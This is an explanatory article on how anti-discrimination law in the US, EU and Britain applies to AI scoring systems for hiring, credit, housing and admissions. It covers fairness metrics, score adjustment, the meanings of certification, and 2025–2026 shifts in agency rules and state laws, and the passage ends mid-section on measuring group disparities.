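# Certifying AI scoring systems under anti-discrimination law: fairness models, score adjustment and proof of compliance

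## Scores, fairness models and the two kinds of discrimination

An AI scoring system takes data about a person and returns a number. Employers use these scores to choose whom to interview, banks to decide who gets a loan, insurers to price policies and universities to admit students. Laws against discrimination cover these decisions whether a person or a machine makes them. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020) points to the technologically neutral wording of the EU's rules. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan) holds that the American statutes apply just as fully, although they predate machine learning.

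A fairness model is a mathematical rule that tests scores against some criterion of fairness, or changes them until they meet it. The mathematics is often exact, but whether a fairness model can certify that scores are lawful depends on what the law requires, and legal requirements are mostly not numerical.

### One application, from data to decision

Suppose a company has 200 applicants for customer-service jobs, 100 men and 100 women. One of the women uploads her CV and takes an online test. A model trained on the records of past employees uses this data to give her a raw score of 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. A raw score is the score before any fairness adjustment. The company has set a cut-off of 70 for interviews, so the software marks her for rejection. A recruiter reviews the applications near the cut-off and sees no reason to overrule the software on hers, so the company rejects her.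 In all, 40 men and 20 women get an interview.

The selection procedure consists of the data, the score, the cut-off and the recruiter's review, and bias can enter at any of these points. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) describes the same sequence for credit decisions, where the data might include credit history, degree certificates and numerical ratings of an interviewer's impression. Some of these data may come from procedures already biased against a group. Even accurate data may let the decision maker infer a person's ethnicity or sex. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that deleting the "sex" column therefore typically changes very little when the rest of the data is rich.

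The organisation that makes a decision often cannot see how the score was calculated. A bank that buys credit scores from a firm such as FICO has neither the training data nor the model. Employers are in much the same position with hiring software, but under US employment law the employer, not the vendor, is responsible for the result.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

If the company's software took five points off every woman's score, that would be direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination.

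Suppose the software takes five points off anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, and more women than men have such gaps because they stayed at home with children. The rule applies to everybody and doesn't mention sex. It may still be indirect discrimination, which means a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The American term is disparate impact.

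Disparate treatment roughly means intentional discrimination. Hacker and colleagues expect deliberate manipulation, such as masking bias in a data set, to count as direct discrimination in the EU too. They expect most other AI cases to count as indirect discrimination, because the disparity is an unplanned side effect of optimisation. Computer scientists often use a simpler rule, under which a model discriminates directly if it uses the protected characteristic as an input. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) treats this as an oversimplification. A company that wanted to keep women out could do so by penalising career gaps, without using sex as an input.

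The classification matters because an organisation can justify a neutral rule by showing good reasons for it, while direct discrimination has only narrow exceptions. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives the example of a women's clothing brand, which may hire only women to model its clothes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, has a similar exception for religion, sex and national origin, but not race, where the job requires it. EU law treats age differently from other characteristics, since member states may allow even openly age-based differences in treatment if these serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

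### The American test and the European test

The American test for indirect discrimination began with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Before Title VII took effect, Duke Power's generating station in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its Labor Department. The best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in the station's four other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the statute took effect, the company began requiring new employees to pass two professionally prepared aptitude tests for jobs outside Labor, in addition to the high-school diploma it already required.

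Neither requirement mentioned race, but at the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

The lower courts found no intent to discriminate and let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court did not disturb that finding, but it reversed. Duke Power had never seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. A vice president testified that the company thought they would generally improve its workforce, yet employees without diplomas were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. Chief Justice Burger wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity." A requirement that shuts out Black applicants and has no demonstrable relation to the job is therefore unlawful, even if the employer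 did not intend to discriminate.

Later rulings, mostly in the 1980s, weakened the precedent, and Congress reaffirmed it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, as Haas (2023), in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, recounts. The 1991 Act put the test into the text of Title VII, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. It has three steps:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
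2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The word "particular" could make it harder to challenge a scoring system. The rejected applicant would have to single out one element, such as the deduction for career gaps, which is difficult if the model blends hundreds of inputs. Under the statute, however, the court may treat the whole process as one practice if she can show that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". It is uncertain how long the three steps will survive in their present form, since the Justice Department argued in an opinion of 9 June 2026, which Morenoff (2026) discusses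 with some approval, that the Constitution requires a narrower version.

Griggs influenced European law, which takes a similar approach. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) covers discrimination at work based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. It treats a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if the rule would put people with one of these characteristics at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary". *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) uses the same definitions for racial and ethnic origin, and the EU's separate legislation on equality between women and men also uses the concepts of direct and indirect discrimination.

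In the career-gap example again, hiring people with up-to-date skills is a legitimate aim. The rule is appropriate only if a gap does indicate outdated skills, and it is hard to call necessary if a twenty-minute skills test would identify those people equally well and exclude fewer women. European law therefore covers less discriminatory alternatives under the word "necessary", as part of the employer's own justification, while American law treats them as a separate step for the complaining party to prove.

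Neither test sets a level of disparity at which a rule becomes unlawful. The employment directive lets national law admit statistical evidence and leaves national courts or other competent bodies to judge the facts. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) counts the lack of a clear-cut rule among the law's weaknesses. It is certainly a weakness for someone writing software, but a fixed number would also have made it impossible to ask the questions above about skills and career gaps.

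### Group fairness and individual fairness

Fairness models need a precise criterion, and most of the criteria fall into two families. Group fairness compares outcomes between groups. A common version, statistical parity, demands equal selection rates:

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

A stricter version requires the same distribution of scores in each group. The company in the example meets neither version. It selects 20% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 0.5, which is below the 0.8 threshold that US agencies use as a rule of thumb.

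Individual fairness compares people. Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that any two individuals who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. Write d(x, y) for how far applicants x and y differ in what matters for the job, and f for the score. Then, for some fixed constant K,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y)

A small difference between two people can then produce only a small difference in their scores. But to define d, somebody has to decide what makes two applicants similar, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) warns that the answer will change from one context to the next. For example, the formula doesn't settle whether a woman with eight years' experience and a two-year gap is similar to a man with eight years and no gap, which is the same question disputed under the career-gap rule.

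Statistical parity has a different weakness, in that outcomes can satisfy it and still be blatantly unfair to an individual. A company would satisfy it perfectly by interviewing its 30 best male applicants and 30 female applicants drawn by lot. Dwork and colleagues gave several examples of this problem. They also proved that individual fairness guarantees statistical parity between two groups if and only if the "earthmover distance" between them is small, meaning that it takes little shifting to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

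To reach parity with the same 60 interviews, the company must invite 30 men and 30 women. It therefore adds ten women with raw scores below 70, including the applicant with 68, and drops ten men with scores above the cut-off, such as a man with 71. Zehlike and colleagues describe a general conflict between three goals: similar people should get similar scores, the scores should reveal nothing about anyone's group, and a person with a higher raw score should never end up behind someone with a lower one. If the groups' raw scores differ, as they usually do, the only way to meet all three goals is to give everybody the same score, which is useless to the company.

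How unfair the swap is to the man depends on whether the scores of 68 and 71 accurately reflect the candidates' ability. The same work uses two "worldviews" from earlier research to mark the extremes. Under "we're all equal", men and women do not differ in ability for the job and any gap in the scores comes from bad measurement or past discrimination, so the woman may well be the better candidate. Under "what you see is what you get", the scores are accurate and the man is the better candidate. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which worldview is right.

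The law has not adopted either family as its standard. Hacker and colleagues connect individual fairness with equality before the law in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and they argue that a court would find it very hard to see indirect discrimination once statistical parity holds. The second claim seems a little too confident. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) stresses that European courts assess all the circumstances case by case, so a system may pass a fairness metric and still lose in court, or fail one and be justified. Parity between men and women can also hide a disadvantage for older women, which is why *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) lists subgroup fairness as a separate paradigm. Title VII expressly does not require employers to give anyone preferential treatment because of a numerical imbalance.

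### Where a fairness model acts, and why group membership is a problem

A fairness model can act on the training data, for instance by correcting old performance ratings that undervalued women (pre-processing). It can act during training by adding a penalty for disparity to the objective that the scoring model optimises (in-processing). Or it can leave the scoring model unchanged and convert its raw scores into adjusted scores (post-processing). Post-processing works with any scoring model, including one the user cannot inspect, so it would suit the bank that buys its credit scores.

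Whichever point the developer chooses, the most accurate way of reaching statistical parity typically requires knowing who belongs to which group, as *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes. The company would apply one conversion to women's scores and another to men's. A woman with a raw score of 71 would then get an interview, while the man with 71 would not, because of his sex. To reduce indirect discrimination against women, the company would have treated him in a way that looks very like direct discrimination.

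American courts have faced this conflict in cases that did not involve AI. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven's fire department had scrapped a promotion exam because Black firefighters passed at a lower rate than white firefighters and the department feared a disparate impact claim. White and Hispanic firefighters who would have qualified for promotion sued, and the Supreme Court held that the department had committed disparate treatment against them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that the legal scholar Pauline Kim reads the ruling narrowly. Because the firefighters had already spent time and money preparing for the exam, she would not extend the ruling to an employer who redesigns a procedure before anyone has relied on it.

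The 1991 Act that added the three-step test to Title VII also forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests by race or sex. EU law allows positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group, only within limits.

### What "certified" can mean

People use the word "certified" for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

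It can mean a mathematical proof that a model has a stated statistical property. For example, Zehlike and colleagues prove that their method of adjusting scores can achieve statistical parity while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. The proof assumes, among other things, that scores vary smoothly across large groups. Zehlike and colleagues warn that a small group may not get its guaranteed share of top places in practice. Hacker and colleagues put the minimum at several hundred people per group, so the 100 men and 100 women in the example would be too few.

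Certification can also mean an attestation, a statement by a person or body that a procedure meets a published standard. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires an assessment of biases that may lead to discrimination. But Ruohonen (2024) observes in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* that the Act leaves existing non-discrimination laws unchanged. A system can therefore meet the Act's assessment requirement and still be challenged under the EU's non-discrimination directives.

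Congress debated a similar question in 1964. A senator proposed an amendment to protect any professionally developed ability test, and opponents objected that employers could then use such tests to discriminate while still complying with the law. The version that passed protects a test only if the employer does not design, intend or use it to discriminate. The federal agency that enforces Title VII concluded that the fact that a test was prepared by people claiming expertise "does not, without more, justify its use". In Griggs, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the agency's reading.

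Finally, "certified" can mean a binding ruling that using the system is lawful. Only a court or another body with legal authority can give one, normally after somebody has been harmed and has sued. American regulators do not review hiring practices in advance the way they review new drugs. Of every 100 US discrimination plaintiffs who litigate to a conclusion, only 4 obtain any relief, according to figures that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite.

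Because there are so few rulings, an organisation that wants assurance in advance has to make do with proofs and attestations. Hacker and colleagues call their own fairness model a "building block for a compliance model". A compliance model is a fairness model that, together with other evidence, shows that a scoring system meets a legal standard. The question from here on is how far a proof or an attestation supports a ruling of lawfulness.

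## Finding the legal standard that applies

A court rules on one use of a scoring system, such as one company's interviews, under the law of one place, rather than on whether the system is lawful in general. Anyone who wants a certificate therefore has to know which law applies. That depends mainly on where the job or the customer is, what the decision concerns and which protected characteristic is involved. The vendor's location matters much less. For example, a warehouse in Texas does not become subject to German law by buying hiring software from a German firm.

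In the United States, the legal standard depends largely on the sector, because Congress has passed separate statutes for different kinds of decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing and mortgages. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every university. Congress leaves most insurance regulation to the states.

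Even within one sector, the legal standard can depend on the protected characteristic. Suppose the hiring software from the earlier example also gives low scores to older applicants. Title VII does not cover age, but the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does, and in Smith v. City of Jackson (2005) the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it. The employer has an easier defence than under Title VII, since it need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees, not rejected applicants, can bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act. Disability is covered by the Americans with Disabilities Act, under which one applicant can complain that a test screened her out, without any statistics about a group.

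An American compliance officer currently also has to ask who would enforce the standard. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to abandon disparate impact in their guidance, rules and enforcement. The agencies now pursue far less than the statutes forbid, but a rejected applicant can still sue over practices that no federal agency would investigate.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

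The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is the fullest statement of the government's position. The office is part of the Justice Department and advises the executive branch on the law. The chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked whether the statute's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. On 9 June the office answered that they were not.

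The office's argument begins with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court reads as requiring equal treatment, not equal results. A neutral law does not violate that guarantee merely because it burdens one race more than another. But nearly every job requirement produces a disparity for some group. If an employer can be liable for the disparity alone, its safest course is to track racial totals and adjust its decisions to balance them, which is itself racial discrimination. New Haven did something close to this when it discarded the firefighters' exam results at issue in Ricci. The government may not discriminate by race, so in the office's view it may not push employers to do so either.

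The office would rather read Title VII in a way that keeps it constitutional than strike it down. Under this reading, a disparity is evidence that helps "smoke out," in the words of Justice Scalia's Ricci concurrence, intentional discrimination that is hard to prove directly. The office models this reading on Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

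To get to that reading, the office places a limit on each step of the three-step test:

- **Causation.** The applicant must show that one specific practice caused the disparity, and she must allege facts to that effect when she first files her suit.
- **Business necessity.** The employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that ordinary selection procedures are related to the job.
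- **Alternatives.** The applicant must prove that another practice would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, with cost counted. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she loses.

Under these limits, the woman who scored 68 would probably lose her case over the deduction for career gaps. The company could say that the deduction helps it find people with up-to-date skills, and it would not need a study to prove this. She could point to the twenty-minute skills test, but the company would answer that the test, unlike the deduction, costs money.

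The opinion is hard to reconcile with Griggs. The office would presume aptitude tests and high-school diplomas to be job-related, although the Supreme Court struck down both requirements in that case. Duke Power's hope that these requirements would improve its workforce sounds a lot like "helpful", and the company lost despite the finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The office replies that this finding was controversial and that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power. That is a fair historical point, given when the company introduced its tests, but the Court did not base its decision on it.

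The presumption is also hard to reconcile with a change Congress made in 1991, because an employer that can rely on it has much less to prove. Two years earlier, in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio, the Supreme Court had ruled that the burden of persuasion on business justification stayed with the employee. Congress overrode that part of the ruling and required the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related.

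Pauline Kim, the legal scholar who reads Ricci narrowly, and Olatunde Johnson of Columbia Law School replied to the opinion in November. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) carries the abstract of their essay. They argue that the doctrine does not conflict with equal protection. They say the office misdescribes the test, because Title VII has never required racial proportionality, and offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

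Kim and Johnson are right about proportionality. An employer whose practice produces a large disparity still wins if the practice is job-related and nobody can identify a less discriminatory alternative. Their point about evidence is less decisive. In Ricci, an employer that feared a lawsuit discarded test results because of race, but one fire department is little evidence of how often this happens. The opinion is a weak account of current law. It could still prove a good forecast, since the Supreme Court expressly left the constitutional question open in Ricci and has just narrowed the Voting Rights Act on similar reasoning.

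The opinion guides the EEOC and the rest of the executive branch. Kim and Johnson point out that it neither binds anyone else nor deserves special weight in court. So the Justice Department's press release went too far in saying that businesses could use aptitude tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because of unequal outcomes. Businesses have less to fear from the federal government, but a private plaintiff can still ask a judge to apply the statute as earlier courts have read it. The opinion also leaves age claims aside, because courts do not review age classifications under the Constitution as strictly as racial ones.

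### The Uniform Guidelines and the retreat of the agencies

The opinion has most directly affected the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted them together in 1978 to tell employers, among other things, how to validate a selection procedure that has an adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the Guidelines' validation requirements unlawful.

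The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC's summer 2026 agenda scheduled the final withdrawal of the Guidelines for November, effective January 2027. By October, the EEOC had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). As of early December, there was no sign that the withdrawal had become final. The Guidelines remain in place until the EEOC publishes a final rule and it takes effect. Removing their record-keeping requirements would take longer, because the EEOC must first propose the removal and take public comments.

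Other agencies have moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal government, cited the June opinion when it removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, but it kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The Labor Department had its own copy of the Guidelines for federal contractors. Its *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed that copy effective 26 October 2026 because the president had revoked the order the contractor rules were based on.

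The EEOC also withdrew its affirmative action guidelines in July, and in October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. In its enforcement plan through 2029, the agency calls for a crackdown on disparate-impact theories, according to HR Dive.

None of this changes Title VII. The rejected applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before she sues. Once the agency issues a notice of her right to sue, she can take the company to court, even if the agency doesn't agree with her. State agencies can also bring cases under their own laws.

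The withdrawal of the Guidelines may both help and hurt employers. The Guidelines were burdensome, but employers that followed them had an officially approved way to prove business necessity. The National Law Review notes that employers can still raise this defence but no longer have an approved method of proving it. Courts may keep using the same validation principles because these draw on decades of research and Supreme Court precedent. A company that discards its validation records because the EEOC no longer asks for them could therefore lose its best evidence.

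### Credit and housing

Federal policy has changed more sharply for credit than for jobs. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised an "effects test" modelled on Griggs. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed that test, effective 21 July. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau takes the position that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

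*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, quotes the regulation's new wording: "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A lender still breaks the rule if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. Under the new rule, a bank would be liable if it put postcodes into its credit score to keep out Black borrowers, but not if its model picked up the same pattern from past repayment data without anyone intending it.

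The courts will have to decide whether the bureau has read the Act correctly. Two non-profit organisations and two consultancies sued the bureau on 27 May, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the bureau's powers, but they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the parties will not finish their written arguments until 12 January 2027. The rule will therefore have been in effect for nearly six months before a judge can consider the full case.

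The bureau has a stronger textual argument under the Act than the government has under Title VII. Congress wrote the three-step test into Title VII in 1991 but has never written anything similar into the credit statute. The challengers rely on committee reports from the 1970s, language that the Act shares with Title VII, and fifty years of consistent interpretation by regulators and courts. Their case is respectable, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That helps the challengers now, but it could just as easily have hurt them under an earlier administration.

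It is sensible for a lender to assume that unintended disparity in car loans or credit cards still carries some federal risk, though less than before. The Act gives borrowers five years to sue, so a court could hear a case about a loan refused today after the policy has changed again.

Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court held that this Act allows disparate-impact claims, but with safeguards against liability based on a statistical disparity alone. An agency cannot overturn that holding by changing its rules.

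The federal housing department, HUD, has nevertheless been scaling back its role in disparate-impact cases. In September 2025 it told its staff to prioritize intentional discrimination over disparate-impact cases, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. On 14 January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting, without replacement, its disparate-impact regulation, which currently defines a discriminatory effect and allocates the burdens of proof. HUD does not call disparate-impact claims invalid. It would leave the courts to decide whether and how they apply, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). In a later notice, HUD still described the change as a proposal.

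An unintended racial disparity in mortgage scores is therefore lawful under the federal credit rule but unlawful under the Fair Housing Act if the lender cannot justify it.

University applicants are in the weakest position to challenge a score. The Supreme Court ruled in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue under Title VI over unintended disparities, and in December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI rules. A rejected applicant who challenges an admissions score under Title VI must prove intentional discrimination.

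### Five states, five answers

State law applies in addition to federal law, and a state can forbid what Washington tolerates.

California allows disparate-impact claims under its Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers employers with five or more employees. Since 1 October 2025, regulations under the Act have expressly covered automated decision systems, and a software vendor can count as the employer's agent. An employer whose score has an adverse impact must show an overriding business purpose and prove that the practice is necessary, not just helpful, to the safe and efficient operation of the business. The Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers businesses that serve the public, is less strict because it generally requires proof of intent.

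New Jersey has the broadest rule of the five. In December 2025, its civil rights agency adopted disparate-impact regulations that cover employment, housing, credit and public accommodations under a single state statute. A practice with a disparate impact is lawful only if it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest and a less discriminatory alternative would not achieve that interest. Hiring scores and credit scores therefore face much the same requirements in New Jersey, although the federal requirements for the two now differ greatly.

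Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground in hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions. An employer can break this rule without intending to discriminate. The Act also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The provision does not mention a business necessity defence, but Illinois courts usually follow Title VII in employment cases and would probably allow one.

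Colorado's standard is the hardest to determine. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, defined to include unlawful differential treatment or impact. The legislature postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers kept looking for a narrower replacement. An organisation with applicants in Colorado should check the text now in force rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version. The standard for insurers is clearer. A 2021 Colorado statute forbids them from using outside consumer data or predictive models that produce a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group, if that outcome goes beyond what the underlying insurance risk explains.

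In Texas, unintended disparity can still be unlawful in employment, although the state's AI statute, unlike Illinois's, requires intent. The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. But the state's older employment statute, chapter 21 of the Labor Code, contains a disparate-impact test close to the federal one, and employees and applicants can sue under it.

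For loans, the National Consumer Law Center names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. A nationwide lender will find it hard to run separate models for lenient and strict states, so it may apply the strictest state's standard everywhere.

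### The reach of the European directives

European law defines indirect discrimination in almost the same way everywhere, so the harder task is to find out whether any directive covers the case. The EU has legislated for one protected characteristic at a time, and coverage is uneven.

Race and ethnic origin have the widest protection. Directive 2000/43/EC applies to employment, social protection, education, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. It therefore covers hiring scores, university admissions scores, credit scores and insurance prices. It does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality.

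For sex discrimination, Directive 2006/54/EC covers employment, and Directive 2004/113/EC covers goods and services but not education. An exception once let insurers charge men and women different prices based on actuarial data. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in the 2011 Test-Achats case, with effect from December 2012.

Directive 2000/78/EC prohibits discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation, but only in employment, occupation and vocational training. Vocational training may include many university courses. The directive does not cover loans, so a credit score that disadvantages people over sixty breaches no EU equality directive. In 2008, the European Commission proposed a directive to close this gap, but the member states have never agreed on it.

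National law often covers discrimination that EU law does not. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal found that a company had discriminated unlawfully when it refused a man credit for an online purchase. The company's score used his sex, age, native language and place of residence, and he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. EU law could have supported his claim about sex, but he needed Finnish law for the one about age.

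European courts can also allow discrimination claims from people outside the disadvantaged ethnic group. In the CHEZ case of 2015, an electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, too high for residents to read. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma brought the claim, and the Court of Justice held that she could rely on the race directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. A score that uses postcodes could lead to the same kind of claim.

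### The British test

The United Kingdom kept its equality law when it left the EU. The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Wales and Scotland and covers work, services, housing and education. Under section 19, a claimant must show that the organisation applies a provision, criterion or practice to everyone, that it puts people who share her characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and that it puts her at that disadvantage. The organisation then loses unless it can show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

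The section covers age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. But coverage varies by sector. For example, financial firms may take age into account in ways that an employer could not.

In Essop v Home Office (2017), the leading case, civil servants had to pass a skills test before they could be promoted. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates over 35 did similarly badly compared with younger ones. Nobody could explain why, and a machine-learning model could present a similar problem. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to show the reason for the disparity. The UK Supreme Court held that they only had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, and that the Home Office could then try to justify the test.

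In Britain, an organisation with an opaque scoring model therefore gains little from saying that nobody knows why women score lower. In the United States, the applicant doesn't have to explain the disparity either, but she usually has to isolate the practice that causes it.

### One hiring score in Texas, California and Germany

The customer-service company uses the same model and the same cut-off of 70 in Houston, Los Angeles and Berlin, and in each city it interviews 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Nobody at the company intended to keep women out, but part of the difference comes from the deduction for career gaps.

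In Houston, the state attorney general has no case under the Texas AI law on these figures alone, because that law requires intent. The EEOC is also unlikely to act. A rejected woman can still sue under Title VII or the Texas Labor Code, and the company would then have to justify the deduction. A plausible explanation would be enough if the judge adopted the Justice Department's reading, but under the older cases the company would need evidence that people with gaps do the job less well.

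In Los Angeles, the applicant could add a claim under California law, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind California courts' reading of that law. The company would have to show that it needs the deduction to run the business safely and efficiently and that the deduction serves that purpose. If the applicant showed that the skills test works equally well and excludes fewer women, the company could lose even after proving that its own method has some value.

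In Berlin, the General Equal Treatment Act, which puts the EU directives into German law, would govern the case. The applicant must first prove facts that suggest discrimination, and the company must then prove that there was none. She may have trouble getting those facts. In the 2012 Meister case, which concerned a software developer rejected twice by a German company, the Court of Justice held that an applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the person it hired. It added that a refusal to disclose any information can count against the employer. If the burden of proof shifts, the company must show that the deduction is necessary even though the skills test exists.

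The company might win in Houston with an argument that fails in Los Angeles and Berlin, even if the statistical report on the model is identical in all three cities. A certificate that does not name the place, the sector and the protected characteristic is therefore little evidence of lawfulness. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

| Place and sector | Characteristics | Is an unjustified but unintended disparity unlawful? | Who can act on it |
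|---|---|---|---|
| US jobs (Title VII) | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, under the three-step test; the Justice Department wants a much weaker one | Private plaintiffs; the EEOC is retreating |
| US jobs (age statute) | Age, from 40 | Yes, unless a reasonable factor other than age explains it | Employees; courts disagree about applicants |
| US credit | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, public assistance and others | Not under the rule in force since 21 July 2026; a court challenge is pending | Private plaintiffs, if a court rejects the rule's reading |
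| US housing and mortgages | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability, family status | Yes | Private plaintiffs; HUD puts intentional cases first |
| US universities (Title VI) | Race, colour, national origin | Not in a private suit | Private plaintiffs, for intentional discrimination only |
| California jobs | Title VII grounds, age, disability and others | Yes, with a strict necessity defence | State agency and private plaintiffs |
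| New Jersey jobs, housing, credit and services | State-law grounds | Yes | State agency and private plaintiffs |
| Illinois jobs | State-law grounds | Yes, with a specific rule for AI | State agency and private plaintiffs |
| Colorado | Varies by statute | Yes for insurers' data and models; check the current text of the AI Act | Insurance regulator for the 2021 statute |
| Texas jobs | Varies by statute | No under the AI law; yes under the Labor Code | Attorney general for the AI law; applicants and employees for the Labor Code |
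| EU jobs | Race, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | Claimants in national courts; equality bodies where national law allows |
| EU credit, insurance and housing | Race and sex; others only under national law | Yes, where a directive or national law applies | As for EU jobs |
| Great Britain, all four sectors | Eight characteristics, with exceptions by sector | Yes, unless the practice is proportionate | Claimants in tribunals and courts; the equality regulator |

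## Measuring the disparity between groups

A claim of indirect discrimination usually begins with a comparison between groups, whichever law applies. Suppose 600 people from ethnic group A and 400 from ethnic group B apply to a retail chain, and its scoring system selects 180 from group A and 80 from group B for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 20/30, or 0.67.

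Lawyers argue about who belongs in the pool, how the analyst sorted people into groups and whether the disparity could be due to chance, though nobody is likely to dispute the arithmetic.

### The applicant pool and the decision

In Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977), a school district outside St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. If its labour market included the city, 15.4% of the qualified teachers were Black, and the district could have expected to hire about 62 Black teachers. Without the city, the share was 5.7% and the expected number was about 23. Chance would almost never produce the larger shortfall, but it could plausibly produce the smaller one. The Supreme Court sent the case back so the trial court could decide which comparison was right.

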